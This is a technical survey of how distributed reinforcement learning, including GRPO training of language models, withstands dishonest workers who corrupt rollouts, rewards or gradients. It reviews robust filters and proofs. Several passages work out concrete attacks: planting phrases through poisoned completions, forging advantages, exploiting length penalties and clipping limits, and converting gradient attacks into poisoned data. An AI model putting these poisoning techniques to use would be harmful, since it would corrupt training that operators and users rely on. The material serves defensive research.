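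The proof concerns supervised learning, where each worker draws from a fixed distribution of data, but its assumptions are about the gradients, which must be unbiased at the worker's current weights, have bounded variance, and come from smooth objectives. A worker that generates fresh rollouts before every local step and follows the plain policy gradient could meet all of these, so the argument probably extends to that case. It does not cover a worker that takes several steps on the same rollouts without correcting for the change in policy, because the later gradients are biased. It also does not cover DiLoCo, which adds outer momentum, or local optimizers that maintain running statistics, although a network training a large language model would be most likely to use these methods.

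## What is guaranteed when workers return rollouts?

When workers return rollouts, the trainer can discard one bad rollout and keep the rest of that worker's batch, so it makes sense to measure an attack by the share of rollouts it corrupts rather than the share of dishonest workers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, prove bounds on how good a policy a trainer can still learn under such an attack. For long tasks these bounds are too loose to guarantee anything, but their filter did well in experiments.

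### An attacker with a budget of rollouts

Suppose training uses $K$ rollouts. The attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm and sees everything that has happened so far. At each step of a rollout, it sees the state, action, reward and next state, and may replace the last two with anything. Its only limit is that it can tamper with at most $\varepsilon K$ rollouts. The proofs also hold when a corrupted rollout reports any state, action and return, so they cover a worker that forges the whole record.

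This attacker can see how a rollout turns out before deciding whether to use some of its budget on it. The model doesn't depend on which worker sent each rollout, so registering a thousand machines doesn't help an attacker unless those machines also supply a larger share of the rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues measure damage by the gap in expected return between the learned policy and the best one. Returns are discounted, so a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's expected return can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

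### Some loss is unavoidable

When a fraction $\varepsilon$ of rollouts is corrupted, every learning algorithm has some environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to find a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ of the best. Collecting more data does not shrink this gap, which is 0.5 out of a maximum return of 100 when 1% of rollouts are corrupted and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99.

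The proof uses two environments that differ only in how often one action succeeds. In both, the policy makes a single choice, which leads either to a good state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a bad state that gives no reward. One action reaches the good state half the time. The other reaches it 49.5% of the time in the first environment and 50.5% in the second, so the best policy avoids this action in the first and takes it in the second. Suppose the trainer is in the first environment and an attacker changes the outcome from bad to good in 1% of rollouts. The data then look exactly like data from the second environment, so the trainer can only guess which environment it is in. The attacker stays within its budget at least half the time, and a guess is wrong half the time, which gives the probability of 1/4.

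This attack works by falsifying what the environment did. It isn't possible when the trainer can compute the outcome from the rollout itself, for example by comparing a final answer with a known one. The lower bound therefore matters more for tasks whose environment runs on the worker's machine, such as playing a game.

### Bounded rewards already limit the damage

Zhang and colleagues next analyse how well an ordinary algorithm, natural policy gradient, performs with no defence. This variant of the policy gradient method here reduces to repeated linear regression. In each iteration, the trainer collects rollouts with the current policy, each of which provides a state, an action and an estimate of the return that followed. The trainer then fits a linear function that predicts the return from known features of the state and action. It multiplies the fitted coefficients by a step size and adds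 the result to the policy's weights, which makes actions with higher predicted returns more likely.

Corrupted rollouts can influence the policy only through the regression. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, like the true averages, each corrupted rollout has a bounded effect on the fit, and a share $\varepsilon$ of them adds a mean squared prediction error of order $\varepsilon$. An existing result about natural policy gradient bounds the lost return in terms of the square root of this error, so the final gap in return is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The attacker may concentrate the corruption in a few iterations, but because of the square root, the bound is largest when the attacker spreads it evenly across iterations.

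Apart from terms that the trainer can shrink by collecting more rollouts, the expected gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{16\,|\mathcal{A}|\,\kappa\,(W^2 + HW)\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $W$ is the greatest allowed length of the coefficient vector, and $H$ is an effective limit on the length of a rollout. The number $\kappa$ measures how well the starting points of the rollouts cover the situations that the best policy reaches, and a good set of starting points can bring it down to 1.

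The constants are so large that the bound guarantees nothing useful at 1% corruption. The features have length at most 1, so predicting returns of up to 100 requires $W$ to be at least 100. With two actions, $\kappa = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1% corruption, the bound is about 57,000 even without the $HW$ term, while the worst possible policy loses at most 100. The bound falls below 100 only if the attacker corrupts fewer than about three rollouts in 100 million. A tighter version for environments with finitely many states gives about 14,000 even with its unstated constants set to 1.

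Most of this comes from the horizon. In a task with a single step and a reward of at most 1, the formula gives 0.8, which is below the maximum. Treating a language model's whole completion as one action would make it a single step, but then $|\mathcal{A}|$ would be the number of possible texts.

The theorem also assumes that every policy's expected return is an exact linear function of features known in advance, that the set of actions is small, and that the trainer can start rollouts from a distribution that gives a small $\kappa$. Nobody has a list of features that would make a language model's returns linear, and the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step and normally starts from the prompt. The theorem explains why bounded rewards help, but a network operator cannot use it to determine how much corruption is safe.

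### Filtering when false rewards have no limit

Without a limit on rewards, one rollout with a reported reward of minus one billion can determine the whole regression. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces the ordinary regression with SEVER, an existing method for fitting a model to partly corrupted data.

1. Fit the regression to all samples that remain.
2. For each sample, compute the gradient of its squared prediction error. This is the direction in which that sample alone would push the coefficients.
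3. Subtract the average gradient and find the direction in which the gradients spread out most.
4. Give each sample a score equal to the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
5. If the average score is below a threshold, stop and return the fit.
6. Otherwise, draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, drop every sample at or above it, and return to step 1.

Each round drops a sample with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. The proof shows that whenever the spread exceeds the threshold, corrupted samples account for at least half of the total score, so on average each round removes at least as many corrupted samples as clean ones.

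Corrupted samples can pass the filter if they are close enough to the clean average to keep the spread down. If 1% of samples sit ten standard deviations from the clean average, they roughly double the variance but move the average by only a tenth of a standard deviation. In general, a share $\varepsilon$ can shift the average by about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ standard deviations without much more than doubling the variance. The prediction error is therefore of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Converting this error to lost return takes another square root, so FPG's gap is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

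Both guarantees rely on good starting points. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a method that explores to find its own starting points. When rewards are bounded, the gap for this method depends on the number of features $d$. The table leaves out all other constants.

| Method | Gap grows with | Value at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Cut in corruption needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method (lower bound) | $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 | 2 times |
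| Natural policy gradient, bounded rewards | $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.10 | 4 times |
| FPG, unbounded rewards | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 16 times |
| Exploring method, bounded rewards | $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$ | $0.52\,d^2$ | 128 times |

A trainer that knows honest rewards lie between 0 and 1 can reject or clip any reward outside that range. The guarantee in the second row then applies, which is better than FPG's and needs no filter. FPG is for tasks whose honest rewards have no natural limit.

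The trainer in this design holds complete rollouts, but SEVER compares gradients, as the robust rules for workers' updates do. Unlike those rules, it gets one gradient per sample instead of one average per worker, so a dishonest worker cannot hide a few extreme rollouts in a large batch of honest ones. Storing separate gradients for 1,000 rollouts would take about 64 terabytes for a model the size of INTELLECT-2's, at two bytes per number. Zhang and colleagues list the resources needed for large networks as an open problem.

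### FPG on simulated robots

In experiments, Zhang and colleagues built the filter into Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a close relative of natural policy gradient that limits how far each update can move the policy. They trained neural networks on six control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the assumptions of a linear value function and a good starting distribution do not hold. The attacker corrupted 1% of rollouts by multiplying their rewards by $-\delta$, using the value of $\delta$ from 1 to 64 that did the most damage to each algorithm.

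Under attack with $\delta = 64$, plain TRPO failed completely in every task. The filtered version, whether attacked or not, did as well as unattacked TRPO. On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, plain TRPO withstood attacks with $\delta$ = 1, 2 and 4, as the theory of bounded rewards suggests. With $\delta = 100$, the attack made plain TRPO teach a simulated cheetah to run backward, while the filtered version still learned to run forward.

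Arithmetic roughly explains why the cheetah ran backward. If the corrupted rollouts otherwise resemble clean ones, the average signal is $0.99 - 0.01\delta$ times the true one, which is negative once $\delta$ exceeds 99. At $\delta = 64$, the average still points the right way but is only about a third of its proper length, so noise from the huge false rewards probably caused much of the failure.

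Zhang and colleagues found that the filter removed a larger share of the corrupted data as $\delta$ rose. Large lies are easy to find, and small ones did little harm in these tests. But the attacker chose only the size of its lies and did not design them to get past the filter. Attacks on workers' updates became much more damaging once attackers optimised the direction as well, and these experiments do not rule out the same for attacks on rollouts.

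The filter in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof. It makes four passes, each time dropping the time steps with the highest scores, until it has removed $2\varepsilon$ of the data, rather than using a threshold and a random cutoff. It removes this much even if nobody is attacking. The trainer also has to supply an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, which the filter in the proof does not need.

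### Knowing who sent each rollout

The lower bound means that some loss remains even with unlimited data. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the loss can vanish. The results are compatible because the attackers differ. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that a fixed minority of workers is dishonest and that the trainer knows which worker sent which data.

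If one worker in a hundred is dishonest in the earlier example with two environments, that worker can report every attempt as a success. But if every worker tries the uncertain action 100,000 times, each honest worker's own success rate is accurate to about 0.16 percentage points, which is easily enough to distinguish 49.5% from 50.5%. An attacker who could instead change 1% of every worker's rollouts would shift all of these rates together.

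Chen and colleagues turn this idea into a rule called Weighted-Clique. For each worker, the trainer averages the quantity it wants to estimate and computes a confidence interval that narrows as the worker supplies more data. The trainer then finds the largest set of workers whose intervals all share a point, and averages their results, weighted by the amount of data. The rule first caps the largest batches so that a dishonest worker cannot increase its weight by claiming an enormous dataset. If $f$ workers may be dishonest, it cuts the $2f$ largest batches to the size of the next largest.

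With ten workers, three of them dishonest, the theorem guarantees at 99% confidence that an estimated success rate is within 0.57 of the truth if each worker supplies 100 rollouts. That error is too large to be useful for a number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 rollouts each, the error is at most 0.057. The error falls with the square root of the batch size, as it does for robust averages of gradients, and Chen and colleagues note that their rate for equal batches matches the one Yin and colleagues proved for gradients. The error can shrink toward zero because large batches are tied to fixed identities, which is possible whether a network filters rollouts or combines policy updates.

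Two algorithms use Weighted-Clique to estimate how valuable each action is in each state. In the online algorithm, every honest worker runs the same policy, and the average loss per rollout tends to zero as training continues. Workers send the trainer an average and a count for each state, action and time step instead of raw rollouts. The offline algorithm uses fixed batches of raw data that the trainer already holds. Its loss also tends to zero with more data, except for the part caused by situations that too few workers have covered. Both algorithms require that fewer than about a third of workers be dishonest, and both work only in environments small enough to list every state. Chen and colleagues leave open the extension to learned value functions, which a language model would need.

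An open network may not satisfy the assumption of fixed identities. If an attacker can freely abandon an identity and register another, each identity has a short history and a wide confidence interval. The trainer is then closer to the setting of Zhang and colleagues, in which some loss is permanent.

Newer theory has improved some of the rates but does not cover adaptive attackers on language models. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the best guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset with a linear value function have a loss proportional to $\varepsilon$, the same order as the lower bound. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) rejects estimates that fall outside a typical range. It assumes that an adversary can replace each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ but cannot alter transitions.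 *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) studies language models trained on corrupted human preferences, so it addresses corruption in how people judge answers, not in how machines generate them.

### False rewards in language model training

For GRPO itself, the closest thing to a guarantee concerns random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a policy that gives a wrong answer to a prompt with probability $p$, and a checker that makes mistakes at fixed rates. Let $J$ be the probability that the checker accepts a right answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In an idealised version of GRPO with learning rate $\eta$, the share of wrong answers changes as

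$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors only slow this down. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. A 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python showed the same switch at $J = 0$.

If random errors flip 1% of rewards, $J$ is 0.98 and training barely slows. An attacker, however, would choose which rewards to flip, and could use the same number of flips to reverse every reward on 1% of the prompts. $J$ would be −1 on those prompts, and the formula predicts that the policy would unlearn them while the average reward hardly changed.

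It also matters whether errors affect whole groups or individual rollouts. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. When they reversed all the rewards in a random 20% of groups, the average score stayed within one percentage point of clean training, although the 95% interval included losses of up to 2.9 points. With 10% of groups reversed, the best score was 0.891, compared with 0.900 for clean training. Reversing 10% of individual rollouts instead gave a best score of 0.864, a figure based on only two runs.

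Prompts that the policy always fails may explain part of the difference. Reversing every reward in the group for such a prompt turns all the zeros into ones, and the group still has no effect because its rewards are equal. Flipping only one reward gives a wrong answer the large advantage that a lone right answer would get.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the more optimistic claims about false rewards. Earlier work had reported good results from training on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong, but at least 16% of those answers were correct. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on truly wrong keys scored 8 to 10% lower on mathematics than one trained on clean keys. When 50% of the answers were wrong, none of the five modified algorithms they tried did much better than basic GRPO.

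These findings are more compatible than the titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the errors tended to cancel. A wrong answer key penalises the right answer and rewards the same wrong one every time, which makes $J$ negative for that prompt. A persistent attacker could produce this second kind of error if workers report their own rewards, but not by sending rollouts alone if the trainer holds the answer key and does the scoring.

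*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) is a language-model filter similar in spirit to SEVER, but it doesn't compute a gradient for each rollout. It uses each completion's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model after the last token. For every two completions of a prompt with different rewards, it takes the direction from the worse one's hidden state to the better one's. A small network, retrained at every iteration, compresses these directions so that most of them line up. GEOALIGN then flags completions whose directions differ from the consensus and replaces each with another completion of the same prompt.

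With 5% of rewards flipped, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GEOALIGN averaged 38.2 on mathematics tests, compared with 37.0 for plain GRPO. GEOALIGN also led without flipped rewards, by 40.4 to 39.8, so its filter recovered about 0.6 of the 2.8 points that GRPO lost when rewards were flipped. The flips were random, and GEOALIGN has no proven guarantee.

### The rare success problem

Filters that remove unusual rollouts can discard the only ones the policy can learn from, because early in training on a hard task, the unusual rollouts are often the successes.

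Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts. The regression predicts a return of 0.01, which is 0.99 below the success and 0.01 above each failure. SEVER's score for the success is therefore 9,801 times as high as its score for a failure. When set for 1% corruption, the version of the filter that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments removes the highest-scoring 2% of the data, probably including every success. Their good results in MuJoCo don't rule out this problem, because those tasks reward progress at every step and so produce few all-or-nothing outcomes.

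Rollouts with extreme rewards are also valuable in language model training. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, generated many completions per prompt and trained only on the subset with the most varied rewards, which always consists of the highest and lowest. This matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. In the model of Rad and colleagues, a policy that never samples a right answer can never learn one, and a filter that deletes all the right answers has the same effect.

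Other defences have versions of this problem. The offline algorithm of Chen and colleagues gives an action in a particular situation no value until the number of workers with data on it is more than twice the number who may be dishonest. With 100 workers, 10 of them possibly dishonest, at least 21 must have tried the action. GEOALIGN adds up a completion's deviations over every success-failure pair it belongs to. In a group with one success and 15 failures, the success belongs to 15 pairs and each failure to one, so the success is the most likely to be flagged. It would then be replaced by a failure, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. GEOALIGN still improved average scores, but it was tested on models that could already solve a fair share of the problems.

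One reply is that SEVER, as analysed in the proof, filters only when the spread is too large. Rewards of 0 and 1 can have a variance of up to 0.25, but one success in 100 produces a variance of only 0.0099. A threshold that allows for the largest honest variance would therefore not remove the success. It would also not remove false successes that a dishonest worker reported at the same rate, so half of the reported successes would be false.

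The trainer could also limit the influence of unusual rewards instead of deleting rollouts. *MC-GRPO* (2026) measures advantages from the group's median reward rather than its mean, which helps most in very small groups. If one completion in five succeeds, the median is 0 and the success keeps a positive advantage, but a forged success would keep one too.

Having other workers repeat the prompt provides new evidence. If the policy really succeeds once in 100 attempts, about 300 more attempts have a 95% chance of producing another success. That is practical for a few surprising results but not for every hard prompt.

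The best way to tell whether a rare high reward is genuine is to recompute it from the rollout, but the trainer can do this only for some tasks, such as those where it can check a mathematics answer or run a program. For these tasks, it doesn't need to treat a high reward as suspicious just because it is rare. Neither this check nor a filter based only on rewards would catch the poisoned completions of Blagoev and colleagues, because those completions give correct answers.

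## Does returning only rollouts limit what a dishonest worker can do?

When the trainer computes the gradient itself, a dishonest worker can no longer send an arbitrarily large vector. Each rollout's effect on the policy is bounded in size and limited to directions that some text could produce. Both limits make sabotage harder but not impossible. They help much less against a worker that wants to teach the policy a habit, since text is an effective way to do that.

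### The updates that a rollout can cause

In the update design, a worker may submit any list of numbers with one entry per weight. In the rollout design with GRPO, rollout $i$ adds this to the update:

$$g_i = \frac{\hat{A}_i}{N} \sum_t c_{i,t} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $o_{i,t}$ is the rollout's $t$-th token, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. The factor $c_{i,t}$ corrects for changes in the policy since the trainer began work on the batch, and clipping can set it to zero. The worker chooses the tokens, and the trainer computes everything else.

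The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$ completions. If one reward lies a distance $D$ above the group's mean, the other deviations must add up to $-D$. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, and is then $D^2/(G-1)$. Adding $D^2$ for the first reward and dividing by $G$ gives a group variance of at least $D^2/(G-1)$, so $D$ is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations. With rewards of 0 and 1, a lone success reaches this limit. *SPPO* (2026), which analyses GRPO to propose an alternative, gives a success an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ when a share $p$ of the group succeeds, which equals $\sqrt{G-1}$ when $p = 1/G$. For $G = 12$ this is about 3.3. The same limit applies to the size of negative advantages.

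The gradient of a single token is also bounded, at least at the network's output. The network gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the chosen token has probability $\pi$, the derivative of its log-probability is $1-\pi$ with respect to its own logit and $-p$ with respect to the logit of any other candidate with probability $p$. The other candidates' probabilities add up to $1-\pi$, so the length of the gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-\pi)$, which is never more than 1.42.

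The gradient in the weights can still be large, because the trainer passes the logit gradient back through the network and each layer may stretch it. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gradient inside the network by multiplying the logit bound by the most that each layer on the way can stretch it. If each of 60 layers could stretch a vector by 10%, the resulting bound would be about 300 times the logit bound. A dishonest worker also chooses the text the network processes, so it can look for text that makes the layers stretch the gradient severely.

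Unlikely tokens have the most influence on the policy update. A token with probability 0.99 has a logit gradient with a norm of at most 0.014, while one with probability 0.001 has a norm of at least 0.999, about 70 times as large. When Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, updating on only the tokens with probability below 0.25 changed the policy in much the same way as updating on all of them. A phrase that an attacker plants in its completions probably contains unlikely tokens, so it would have a disproportionate effect on the update until the policy had learned it.

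The limit on direction is harder to quantify. Each rollout contributes one vector, and INTELLECT-2 trained on 4,096 rollouts per round. An attacker supplying 1% of them has 41 vectors to combine in a space with 32 billion dimensions, so it can't reproduce an arbitrary target exactly. But it can choose those vectors from an enormous set. If the model has 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ completions of 1,000 tokens, and the attacker needs only a few dozen whose gradients point partly in a harmful direction.

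An attacker can push the policy in some harmful directions without any search. Training on a rollout with a positive advantage has the same effect as ordinary training on its text, weighted by the advantage. The attacker can therefore teach the policy anything that fits into a completion with a correct answer. The poisoned completions of Blagoev and colleagues work this way.

### How clipping caps a token's weight

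The factor $c_{i,t}$ is normally the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the trainer began work on the batch. GRPO drops the token from the gradient once this ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ if the advantage is positive, or once it falls below $1-\varepsilon$ if the advantage is negative. The standard method sets no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative, on the theory that the policy should move away quickly from bad text, so a token whose probability has risen a hundredfold counts a hundred times as much.

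Jaghouar and colleagues found that this gap caused gradient spikes and contributed to the collapse of training, even without an attacker. They added a second limit, $\delta$, so that a token with a negative advantage also drops out once its ratio exceeds $\delta$. INTELLECT-2 used $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\delta = 4$ and groups of 16, for which the largest advantage is 3.87. If the trainer computes the advantages, these settings limit a token's weight to $1.2 \times 3.87 = 4.6$ when its advantage is positive and $4 \times 3.87 = 15.5$ when it is negative. A rollout can therefore push the policy away from a token over three times as hard as it can push it toward one.

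Clipping also slows the learning of a planted phrase. If a token in the phrase started with a probability of 0.001 and clipping held its growth to exactly 20% per round, it would take about 34 rounds to reach one half. In practice, a single step can overshoot the limit, and other tokens' gradients can keep raising the probability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that the ratio varies most for unlikely tokens, so clipping removes them more often. If the trainer makes enough updates from the same rollouts, likely tokens can come to dominate the gradient, reversing the pattern that Yang and colleagues observed.

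The penalty for drifting from a reference model can exceed these limits. In the version of GRPO that Yang and colleagues analyse, it adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ to a token's weight, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the token and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's. With $\beta = 0.001$, a token with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model and one in a million under the policy would have a weight of about 500. An honest worker would almost never sample such a token, but a dishonest one can write it into a rollout. This pulls the policy back toward the reference model, so it could undo training but not teach the policy anything new.

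INTELLECT-2 also clipped the length of each batch gradient to at most 0.1. This limits how far the policy can move in one step, but not an attacker's share of that step. If honest rollouts contribute a gradient of length 0.1 and malicious ones contribute a gradient of length 0.9 at right angles to it, clipping shrinks both by the same factor, and the policy still moves mostly in the malicious direction.

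A worker can increase its influence on the policy update by writing longer completions. INTELLECT-2 gave every token equal weight, so a completion of 32,000 tokens counted eight times as much as one of 4,000 tokens with the same advantage. Its reward function deducted 0.0003 for each token above or below a target length, so a completion 22,000 tokens over its target would lose 6.6 points, while a correct answer earned only 1. A dishonest worker could exploit this penalty by filling an overlong completion with sound reasoning. In a group with honest completions, that completion could receive an advantage close to −3.87, which would make the policy less likely to reason that way even though the trainer had computed every number correctly.

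### When workers report their own rewards

The limits above assume that the trainer computes the rewards and advantages. If workers report the rewards and the trainer computes only the advantages, the ceiling of $\sqrt{G-1}$ still holds, because the proof doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. But an attacker can now give a wrong answer a positive advantage and lower the advantages of honest completions in its group. If it reports a reward of a million for one of 16 completions, that completion's advantage is 3.87 and the other 15 get about −0.26 each, including the correct ones.

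A worker that reports advantages directly has even more freedom to cheat. In an honest group of 16 completions, the advantages add up to zero and their squares average 1, so their absolute values total at most 16. Suppose a trainer relies on preset bounds, as INTELLECT-2 did, and accepts any advantage between −3.87 and 3.87, the range that honest groups can produce. A dishonest worker could claim +3.87 for all 16 completions, for a total of 62. Each value would pass the check, even though no set of rewards could produce all 16 together.

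Discarding rollouts after they arrive can also raise a dishonest worker's share of the batch. Jaghouar and colleagues discarded groups in which every completion got the same reward, and kept collecting until they had a full batch with nonzero advantages. Suppose a dishonest worker supplies 10% of the groups and mixes right and wrong answers in each, while 40% of honest groups have equal rewards. After those honest groups are discarded, the dishonest worker supplies about 16% of the batch. It can do this even if the trainer scores the answers, provided it can solve the problems.

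Giving each rollout more influence also reduces the number of rollouts an attack needs. Training can settle at the attacker's chosen weights only if the malicious and honest gradients cancel there. If the honest rollouts' average gradient has size 1 and no malicious rollout's gradient can exceed 4, at least a fifth of the batch must be malicious. If false advantages raise that limit to 16, the minimum falls to about 6%. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) derives the corresponding threshold for supervised learning, the share of poisoned data that any attack must exceed to produce a given model.

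### Poisoned data can imitate false gradients

A limited set of updates is little protection if it contains the attacker's favourite ones. The strongest theoretical reason to worry about this is the equivalence that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022. It covers personalised federated learning, where a shared model $\rho$ links the participants' personal models $\theta_n$, and $D_n$ is participant $n$'s data. Training minimises

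$$\sum_n \Big[ \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \| \rho - \theta_n \|^2 \Big]$$

The first part measures how badly each personal model fits its data, and the second penalises its distance from the shared model. An attacker wants to move $\rho$ to a chosen target. By the theorem, the attacker can do this by sending false gradients that converge if and only if a false dataset could bring $\rho$ arbitrarily close to the target.

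The proof converts the false gradients into a false personal model, and then that model into data. At the target, the attacker's gradients have settled at some vector $g$. An honest participant with personal model $\theta$ would send $2\lambda(\rho - \theta)$, so a participant whose model was fixed at $\rho - g/2\lambda$ would send $g$. The attacker then generates a large dataset labelled by this false model. Given enough data from any participant, the system provably recovers that participant's model, so it learns the false one.

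Suppose the model has one weight and $\lambda = 1$, and two honest participants have so much data that their models stay at 0. An attacker wants the shared weight to be 5. At 5, each honest participant sends a gradient of 10, so the attacker must send −20 to cancel these. A participant with a personal weight of $5 + 20/2 = 15$ would send the same gradient, and the average of 0, 0 and 15 is 5. The attacker therefore submits data labelled by a model with a weight of 15, then follows the algorithm faithfully.

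Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with ten honest participants, who had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to label every digit as the next one up, so that it would always be wrong. It generated random images near the boundaries between classes, where labels convey the most about a model, and 2,000 of them were enough for an effective attack. Replacing the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance stopped the original gradient attack, because it limits each participant's pull on the shared model to $\lambda$.

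Several conditions of the theorem fail for an open reinforcement learning network. The losses must be convex, meaning roughly that they have a single valley, and the system must recover a participant's weights from its data. Deep networks generally don't allow this recovery, since swapping two neurons gives different weights that compute the same function. The theorem can apply to the last layer alone if the others are fixed, but the attacker then has to find inputs that produce the internal vectors it needs. Boudou and colleagues also point out that the equivalence covers systems that average updates without a robust rule.

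The attacker must also be free to choose the labels on its data. In the rollout design, the label is the reward, so the attacker can choose it if the network accepts the rewards that workers report, but not if the trainer scores completions itself.

Experiments can test what the theorem leaves out. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) converted gradient attacks into poisoned training data for neural networks that classify small photographs. At every training step, their attacker sees the current weights and computes a harmful gradient from its own sample of clean data. It then adjusts the pixels of its poisoned images until they produce a similar gradient. This attacker is more like a rollout worker than an ordinary data poisoner is, because it makes new data for every step.

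With plain stochastic gradient descent and averaging, poisoning 1% of the data made three out of four runs diverge. The attack used harmful gradients that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. When 5% of the data was poisoned, MultiKrum set to tolerate 10% still accepted 91% of the poisoned images' gradients. Poisoned data can therefore wreck a neural network, and applying a robust rule to the resulting gradients may not prevent this.

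The limits on data did help when the trainer used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the typical size of recent gradients. Sending false gradients directly reduced accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing, with only 1% contamination. Poisoned images never reduced accuracy that far. Even at 20% contamination, they lowered the best accuracy only from 67% to between 61% and 63%, although reaching it took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of 4. This result is encouraging for language models, whose trainers nearly always use Adam or a close variant.

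Bouaziz and colleagues also found that the attack weakened when they required valid pixel values, and weakened further when each image had to stay very close to a real photograph. Text is likely to restrict an attacker even more, because an attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token. If the trainer does the scoring, the text also needs a correct answer to earn a positive advantage. However, these attacks all aimed to ruin the model. An attacker that wants to plant a phrase can use text containing that phrase, which naturally produces the gradient it wants, so it doesn't have to imitate a gradient that is hard to match.

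### What the proofs say about the gap

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, asked whether defending against arbitrary vectors is excessive if the real threat is bad data. For a broad class of supervised problems, they found that the best achievable training error is of the same order in both cases:

$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

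Here $f$ of $n$ workers are dishonest, $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest workers' objectives differ, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. No algorithm of the kind considered can beat this bound when the dishonest workers only poison their data. An algorithm that combines momentum with the trimmed mean achieves the bound even when they send arbitrary vectors.

With one shared pool of prompts, $\zeta$ is zero and dishonest workers can again only delay training. The training time due to sampling noise grows in proportion to $(1+f)/n$, so with three dishonest workers in ten it is about four times as long as with none. But an attacker that corrupts a share $b/m$ of every worker's data does permanent damage of order $(b/m)\,\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single samples, even if $\zeta$ is zero. In the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Chen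 and colleagues, too, a loss could vanish only if the corruption stayed with particular workers.

Boudou and colleagues found a difference between the two kinds of attack by instead measuring how much the trained model changes when one honest training example changes. They call this uniform stability, and it limits the gap between the model's performance on its training data and on new data. If a single example can change the model a lot, the model may do well on its training data and badly on new data. The table gives the extra instability that dishonest workers cause when losses are convex and the trainer uses SMEA, the rule that averages the $n-f$ vectors with the smallest spread. $O$ means at most this order of size, $\Omega$ means at least this order, and $\Theta$ means both.

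| Dishonest workers | Arbitrary vectors (Byzantine) | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| $f < n/3$ | $O\big(\sqrt{f/(n-f)}\big)$ | $\Theta\big(f/(n-f)\big)$ |
| $n/3 \le f < n/(2+\nu)$, for a fixed $\nu > 0$ | $\Theta\big(\sqrt{f/(n-f)}\big)$ | $\Theta\big(f/(n-f)\big)$ |
| $f$ close to $n/2$ | $\Omega\big(\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}\big)$ | $\Theta\big(f/(n-f)\big)$ |

Ignoring constant factors, with four dishonest workers in ten, the penalty from poisoned data is $4/6 = 0.67$, while the penalty from arbitrary vectors is at least $\sqrt{4/2} = 1.41$, about twice as much. This lower bound holds whenever at least a third of workers are dishonest. The gap widens as the dishonest share approaches a half.

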